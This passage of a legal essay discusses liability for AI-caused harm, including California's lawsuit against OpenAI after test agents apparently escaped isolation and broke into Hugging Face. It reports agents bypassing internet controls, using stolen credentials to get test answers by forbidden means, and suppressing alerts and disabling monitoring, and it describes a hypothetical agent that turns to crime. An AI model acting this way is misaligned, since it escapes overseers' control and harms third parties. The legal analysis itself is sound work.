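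Nguyen and colleagues propose that American states adopt joint and several liability for parties that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause an indivisible harm. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for toxic spills. If jurors shifted the AI's blame onto a user with no money, the victim could still collect that share from the company, as long as the jury found the company at least partly at fault. The proposal does not help when the blame shifts to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments by the first measure. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that it could be expensive for small companies.

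The rule could also be expensive for overseers, because it covers users. If the company were bankrupt, a freelance editor who was 5% at fault might owe the author nearly all the damages. Freelancers have no employer to pay for them, as employees usually do. Limiting the rule to companies would protect victims almost as well, since individual users can rarely pay large damages.

### The Hugging Face break-in

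In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. These doctrines now have to be applied to a case where nobody reviewed the AI's individual actions. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The table separates what the companies have reported from what the state alleges in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It also draws on Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

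| | Reported by the companies | Alleged by California |
|---|---|---|
| **Escape** | OpenAI: experimental models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment |
| **Warnings** | OpenAI: it learned of the attack from Hugging Face | OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks |
| **Damage** | Hugging Face: the agents accessed five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models or data | OpenAI's practices endanger the public at large |
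| **Other incidents** | OpenAI: it has published some of them | OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times but disclosed only 27 cases |

OpenAI had the most power to prevent the attack. It could have postponed the test, cut the computers off from the internet or watched the agents more closely. Hugging Face had much less power. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and a company can hardly repair a flaw that nobody has discovered. An OpenAI employee on duty that weekend might have been able to stop the test, but only if an alert had shown that stopping it was necessary.

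A duty of care is also fairly easy to establish. A company that tests software designed to break into computers should take care that the software does not break into other people's, just as a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus should keep it contained.

The case will probably depend mostly on foresight. Bonta calls the attack entirely foreseeable, and OpenAI's decision to build an isolated environment suggests it foresaw that agents might reach the internet. OpenAI's best reply is that it had good reason to trust the isolation. Whether it did depends on the warning signs, and the phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different accusations about them. If employees saw the signs and carried on, they knowingly took the risk. If nobody saw them, the fault lies with the monitoring and whoever decided how much of it to have. Bonta also points to OpenAI's report in October that agents inside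 the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That is a reason for a court to order changes now, but weak evidence of what OpenAI knew in July.

If Hugging Face sued for the cost of its investigation, negligence would be the natural claim. Product liability would fit poorly, because OpenAI had not put the experimental models on the market and Hugging Face is a company rather than an individual. Comparing the agents to employees works better. According to Hugging Face, the agents were trying to obtain the answers to the test, so they were pursuing the task OpenAI had set, but by forbidden means. Employers often have to pay when an employee breaks the rules to get the job done.

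California's ban on blaming autonomous AI could prevent OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted by themselves. But the ban applies to lawsuits alleging that AI harmed the plaintiff. The plaintiff here is the people of California, and lawyers may dispute whether the people suffered the kind of harm the law requires.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about safety, and of public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. He did not bring a negligence claim. The state can therefore sue without showing that anyone lost money, but the lawsuit is not designed to compensate Hugging Face. According to Xinhua, the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, though a court could count violations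 differently and reach a much higher figure. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a weak defence, because a danger known across the industry is easier to foresee. It might also be a reason to sue the other laboratories, as four nonprofit organisations have done. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of unfair competition over incidents in which their AI acted without human control. Another nonprofit had already sued OpenAI over the same attack,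 according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

None of these claims requires a court to decide which person at OpenAI was to blame. The state's complaint names the two OpenAI entities and up to 100 unidentified "Does", which lets the state add defendants later. It names no engineer or manager.

### Payment without a wrongdoer

Strict liability would simplify many of these cases, because a developer would pay for the harm its AI caused without anyone having to prove what its staff foresaw. The EU Directive describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to apportion the risks of modern technology fairly. But because it is meant to apportion risk, a victim who wants to know who did wrong may be compensated without finding out.

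The objection has some force. In a negligence case, the client's lawyers have to find out who tested the assistant and what the vendor knew. Under strict liability they only have to show that the product was defective and caused the loss, so the manager who cancelled the tests may never have to explain why. The company might come to treat compensation as an ordinary business cost. And a company that took every precaution would owe a victim the same amount as one that took none, although it should have fewer victims to pay.

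Criminal law cannot easily separate paying for harm from being blamed for it, because a conviction condemns the person convicted. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who gives an AI agent a lawful goal. The agent decides to commit a crime and hires people through online job platforms to carry out parts of it. The user did not intend a crime, the hired workers may not know they are taking part in one, and the agent cannot have a guilty mind in law. Krook would close this gap partly with strict criminal liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, and with corporate offences for developers. Strict liability is fair to a user who ignored a well-known danger, but much less fair to a worker who was paid to deliver a sealed parcel and had no way of knowing what the agent was planning. Making the developer compensate the victim would not require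 condemning the user or the worker.

Under strict liability, it is still possible to look for the wrongdoer after the victim has been paid. The company that paid has a reason to sue others for their share, and each side will produce evidence against the other. The firm would try to show that the vendor concealed a weakness, for example, and the vendor might reply that the firm never read the manual. But companies often settle such disputes privately, and a client who has been paid usually has no right to see the evidence. A client who wants an explanation as well as the money should therefore ask for it before settling their own claim.
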